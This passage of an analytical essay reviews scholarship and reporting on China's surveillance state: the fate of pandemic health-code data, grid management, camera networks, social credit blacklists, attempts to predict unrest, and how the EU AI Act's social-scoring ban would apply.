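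In November 2022, thousands of people took some risk to join the largest protests in China since 1989 and demand an end to the harshest pandemic controls. Their actions may be a better guide to public opinion. They opposed the whole policy, so their anger cannot be attributed to the health codes alone, but the acceptance described in 2021 had clearly weakened.

### What happened to the codes and the data

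The government abandoned its zero-COVID policy on 7 December 2022, and people no longer had to scan a code to enter shops, trains or offices. The data remained in government databases. In Yicai Global's *Experts Suggest Destroying Privacy-Related Data as China Ditches Health Code*, Zheng Lei, a professor at Fudan University, said officials should destroy, seal or anonymise test results and records of venues visited, which had not existed before the pandemic. He wanted the other data returned to the agencies that had originally held it.

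The central government let local officials decide what to do with the data, and they made different choices, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Messy Afterlife of China's Covid Data* (2023). In February 2023, Cai reported in *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code* that Guangdong was the first province to announce that it would delete everything its health code app had collected. Sixth Tone reported that the city of Wuxi said in March it had deleted a billion pieces of personal information and shut down 40 apps.

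Beijing, Shanghai and Guizhou chose to merge their codes into platforms for other public services, though experts told the South China Morning Post that this lacked a sufficient legal basis. Shanghai's big data centre said its code had uses beyond the pandemic, and the city later announced that the code would become a permanent city code. This is function creep by both definitions that Bernot and colleagues give, although a code for using public services is not necessarily a tool for controlling people.

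The forecast was therefore right about some of the technology and wrong, or at least unproven, about the rest. Some cities kept their platforms, but the colour codes that restricted people's movements were dropped, and at least two governments say they destroyed their data. There is also little evidence that the State Council directed the outcome, as the paper predicted it would.

The state has continued to connect its databases for other reasons. In November 2022 it announced plans for a nationwide health information platform, with data sharing between health bodies and other institutions by 2025, Asia Times reported. Jamestown Foundation's *Databases Centralized for AI Development* describes a newer plan for state-managed datasets that are "physically distributed but logically centralized". This resembles the pattern Trauth-Goik and Bernot found in the 2015 reforms, so it is hard to tell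 how much of today's data sharing would have happened without the pandemic.

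## What the authors conclude about government by data

Bernot and Trevaskes treat the pandemic as one stage in a programme that began before it. In 2019 the Party's Central Committee made "modernisation of governance capacity" the theme of a plenary meeting. Governance capacity is the Party's term for the state's ability to carry out its aims. In its plan for 2021 to 2025, the government set out to increase this capacity with big data. "Smart governance" refers to the data platforms, apps, sensors and rules that officials use to do this.

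Bernot and Trevaskes mainly argue in the yearbook chapter that services and surveillance grow together. When a local government moves its services online, residents deal with fewer layers of bureaucracy and can see more of what officials do, but officials can also see more of the residents. Bernot and Trevaskes think that people in many and perhaps most parts of Chinese society welcome the change because the technology makes them feel safer or saves them trouble. But the convenience also hides the coercion. Police who can follow someone through data have less need to confront them or invite them "to drink tea", a euphemism for informal questioning, so people may not realise how far the state reaches into their lives.

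### Grids, cameras and target populations

Grid management applies this approach to a single neighbourhood. Local authorities divide residential areas into units of about one hectare, though the size varies with population and the risk officials expect. Each grid has a manager, a supervisor, a police officer, a firefighter and members recruited from the residents. Staff and volunteers note visitors and watch over households, while software maps the grid and connects it to the police and public service bureaus.

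In Daqing, a city in the north-east, residents can use an app to tell grid staff about hazards such as broken streetlights. An AI system rates each community's safety, and a low rating can harm an official's chances of promotion. In parts of Guizhou province, people contact the police through groups on WeChat. One group helped find a lost child. Hotels also use the groups to submit their guests' registration records, and residents use them to report neighbours they believe to be mentally ill and dangerous.

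These cases illustrate the argument well, since one chat group serves both purposes. They are weaker evidence of results, because Bernot and Trevaskes took them from the website of the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, the Party body that oversees law and order, which has an interest in publicising successes.

The camera networks began mainly in cities. Under the Skynet project, cameras read number plates and recognise faces, and software can flag a non-resident entering a gated community. Snow Bright, which ChinaFile translates as "Sharp Eyes", extended coverage to villages and the outskirts of cities. In Linyi, where officials first tried it, villagers could watch live footage on their televisions and report a concern with a button on the remote control.

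The planning agency wanted cameras in all "key public spaces" by the end of 2020. Bernot and Trevaskes describe Snow Bright as mostly complete in 2021, but that September the Commission was still telling local authorities to deal with blind spots. ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* gives a likely reason: many central and local bodies built the country's surveillance in overlapping waves over several decades, and some waves missed parts of the country.

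Chinese police divide people into categories and monitor some more closely than others, a practice that scholars of surveillance call "social sorting". One category, "target populations", includes fugitives, drug users, prostitutes and political activists, and the police can track their movements and communications. Bernot and Trevaskes warn that this can isolate people from the rest of society. The most severe case they describe is Xinjiang, where the authorities combine biometric, communications and financial data on Uyghurs and other minorities. Visiting a mosque or planning a journey there can trigger a police response.

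### Social credit as "light behavioural engineering"

Social credit is mild by comparison, which is probably why Bernot and Trevaskes call it "light" behavioural engineering, although they do not explain the adjective. The system engineers behaviour through penalties. Because the Party links trustworthiness to its Socialist Core Values, the official virtues it wants all citizens to adopt, a penalty for an unpaid debt is also a moral lesson.

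Knight (2025), in *Trust is good, control is better*, finds the same ambition and traces it to a belief, older than the Party, that government can and should improve people's characters. The Party combined this belief with great confidence in information technology.

Szwajnoch (2025) analysed more than 400 Chinese documents for *Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance* and, like MERICS, found that in practice social credit mostly enforces existing law. Some local pilots went further, and one household scheme, the Caihe Score, may have assessed political attitudes. But the central government has since banned penalties for low scores.

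### Party ideology in surveillance advertising

Trevaskes and Bernot returned to the Party's ideas in *Surveillance Infrastructure in China* (2023). They start from the premise that cameras and software can detect behaviour, but ideology largely determines which behaviour the authorities regard as risky or deviant. They discuss six ideological concepts about governance under Xi Jinping that have helped to widen the scope of surveillance. In their view, these concepts make surveillance a political duty shared by state bodies, social organisations and companies, which must all contribute to "society-building" and ultimately to Xi's goal of National Rejuvenation.

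They found the concepts by looking for Party terms in promotional material from Hikvision, a large manufacturer of surveillance cameras, and other firms in the industry. This is a sensible way to learn how companies present their products to the state, and it shows that Party language has spread well beyond official documents. It cannot show that the products work as advertised. It also cannot show that the concepts caused surveillance to expand, because a company that wants a government contract will use the language its customer likes. An official might buy the cameras to reduce theft and use the ideology only to justify the budget.

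### Whether the police can predict unrest

Bernot and Trevaskes make two judgements about the system's power that are hard to reconcile. They write that predictive policing is already advanced enough for the authorities "to quickly squash any social unrest". But they consider comparisons with Orwell exaggerated, because regional systems often do not work together, staff lack training, and resources are inadequate or unevenly distributed.

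Both could be true if the police concentrated their best equipment where they expected trouble. The protests of November 2022 suggest that the first claim is too strong. A fire in an Ürümqi apartment block killed ten people, and many blamed lockdown measures for hindering the victims' escape. Within days, crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. These are among the most heavily monitored places in China, but surveillance did not prevent the protests.

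Surveillance was more useful to the police afterwards. Officers filled the protest sites and checked people's phones in the street. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that they had also used phone location data and facial recognition to find protesters. The demonstrations soon ended, though by then the government was about to abandon the policy that had provoked them. The police could evidently identify and deter protesters, but there is little sign that they had predicted the protests. Outsiders cannot rule out that they had warnings and decided to wait.

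Chinese institutions were still working on early detection three years later. AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* (2026) reported on a Fujian Police Academy patent document, published in December 2025, for an AI system to detect "potential mass incidents". According to China Media Project's *Chinese surveillance gets the AI treatment* (2026), the system uses sound sensors, cameras and official reports to alert police as soon as an incident starts to develop. If it misses one, it reviews the recordings to improve. Institutions across China proposed similar systems over the previous year, some using social media posts and satellite images. A patent shows only what its owner hopes to build, but these proposals suggest that police did not yet have a satisfactory way to spot a crowd forming.

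### Could China become a "data state"?

The legal scholars Anne Cheung and Yongxi Chen are more worried about what would happen if the state joined its systems together. In *From Datafication to Data State* (2021), they define a data state as one that can comprehensively monitor, evaluate and control people by turning their lives into data, leaving them little room to defend their autonomy. They identify three functions of social credit: rating financial credit, regulating markets and society, and promoting official values. They argue that if the state fully integrated these functions and connected them to its other data programmes, a person's "data self" would come to dominate the living person, whose records would matter more than anything they could say in reply.

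This argument is conditional, so the fragmentation of today's system does not refute it, but its relevance depends on how likely the condition is. Cheung and Chen acknowledged that implementation had been inconsistent, but thought the state appeared to have met its institutional and technical targets by the end of 2020. Later research found much less integration. Knight describes social credit as a system of sub-systems in a "honeycomb-like pattern of siloes", whose differing technical standards make them hard to connect.

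Some of this fragmentation comes from how the Party rules. Knight explains that the leadership divides authority into small units so that interest groups cannot combine against it, and tolerates the resulting inefficiency. If that is right, better software will not be enough to integrate the system. Critics in China also complain that local officials use social credit as a "big basket" for whatever problem they have, because this is easier than passing a law.

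Szwajnoch finds that the problems start in the central government, where agencies often use social credit for their own purposes. A national blacklist for offences such as spreading rumours online exists on paper but does not operate. Several dozen teachers have been blacklisted for violating the Party line, compared with millions of people blacklisted for disobeying court orders to pay. Planning documents called for joint punishment of people who disrupt social order by gathering crowds, but Szwajnoch found no detailed rules for it. A likely reason is that fixed penalties would give officials less flexibility in dealing with protests.

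Knight and Szwajnoch are not entirely independent sources. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, co-supervised Knight's thesis and advised Szwajnoch on hers, and Szwajnoch is one of Bernot's five co-authors on the 2026 article. But they used different evidence. Knight studied Jiangsu province in detail, while Szwajnoch compared central and local documents. Szwajnoch did no fieldwork in China and relied mainly on official texts, which would not reveal a secret programme. She also accepts that well-organised data sharing could greatly extend what the state can do with its records.

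A data state could develop without social credit. In May 2026 the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) drew attention to reports that private Chinese companies were developing tools that would let the government build detailed profiles of individuals and even predict their behaviour. Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, asks why Beijing would need a score for the whole population, most of whom are "well-behaved", when it already has covert tools for suppressing particular groups. Police single out target populations, which supports Brussee's point and suggests that Cheung and Chen's warning applies better to police databases than to blacklists.

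### How far social credit is algorithmic

Algorithmic governance is government that uses automated data processing to make or shape decisions about people. Blacklisting barely fits this definition, because courts and agencies decide for themselves whom to list. Brussee calls the whole social credit system "lowly digitalized".

Automation matters more once a person's name is on the list. Cheung and Chen call the punishments "semi-automated" and object that they are disproportionate and based on evaluations that ignore a person's circumstances. A ticketing system, for instance, can reject a debtor's identity number without anyone asking why the debtor needs to travel. A simple list can therefore cause some of the harm people fear from a sophisticated algorithm.

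Ratings of companies come closer to algorithmic governance. Brussee reports that the market regulator planned to grade companies from A to D nationwide and use the grades to decide how closely to supervise them. Such ratings can be uninformative. Alibaba, for example, had the highest possible score in Zhejiang province despite its monopolistic behaviour. Brussee concludes that a score covering everything a person does would be worthless in practice.

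AI could make broader ratings more attractive to officials. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) summarised a study by Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, published in October in the *Journal of Sichuan Normal University*. Lin examines ratings that turn people's online and offline activities into scores, which officials use to assess risks and predict behaviour. He expects AI to make agencies more efficient and better at assessing risk, but warns of opaque decisions, discrimination and mass surveillance. Poor data or a badly designed model could also produce unfair results. Even a rating with no formal legal effect can affect a person's access to healthcare, loans and government programmes.

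"Social rating" in this sense is wider than social credit. Lin's examples include a platform in Anhui province that combines databases to find people on low incomes and improve how welfare is delivered to them. Lin's study is a warning about where government ratings could lead, not evidence that AI decides who goes on a blacklist.

### What the EU's ban would cover

The European Union has prohibited some AI ratings of this kind since February 2025. Article 5 of its AI Act covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It bans these systems if the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate to the behaviour, or in a setting unrelated to the one where the data came from.

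The ban would probably not apply to China's debtor blacklist, although the blacklist causes unfavourable treatment in unrelated settings, such as air travel. A court lists the debtor for disobeying a particular order, and no AI system evaluates the debtor's conduct over time. The ban would be much more likely to cover the ratings that Lin describes. Kuo, who wrote about social credit and the EU's law when it was still a draft, also deals with blacklists and local scores separately.

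China has joined a United Nations pledge against using AI for social scoring, which Brussee says puzzled people who believed a national score existed. The government could keep that pledge without removing anyone from its blacklists.

### Safeguards under one-party rule

Bernot and Trevaskes end their chapter by warning that punishing people through data can push them to the margins of society and damage the public trust on which the Party depends for its legitimacy. The obvious remedy is to make the systems more transparent and hold officials accountable for how those systems work. Bernot and Trevaskes do not set out such safeguards, but Lin calls for transparent procedures, reliable algorithms and clear limits on administrative power.

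This is possible under one-party rule. Suining, a county in Jiangsu, consulted residents before it began scoring them in 2010, and revised its plan 19 times. It then printed people's names, addresses and scores on the front page of the local newspaper. After the investigative newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* attacked the scheme, journalists and academics across the country joined in. According to Knight, officials responded by dropping some of the deductions, but did not tell the media exactly which ones.

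Nationally, too, official media criticised local scoring before the central government restricted it, but the leadership had its own reasons to restrain local officials. Accountability is harder when the complaint is about the state itself. Szwajnoch found that the national penalty list contains no measures against serving civil servants who break trust, even by taking bribes, although the Party can discipline them in other ways.

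Bernot and Trevaskes limit their claim about transparency to local government and to agencies dealing with "non-political matters". Safeguards will probably have the same limits. A company can apply to have a repaired breach taken off a public website, but an activist is unlikely to learn what the police have recorded about them, let alone get it corrected.
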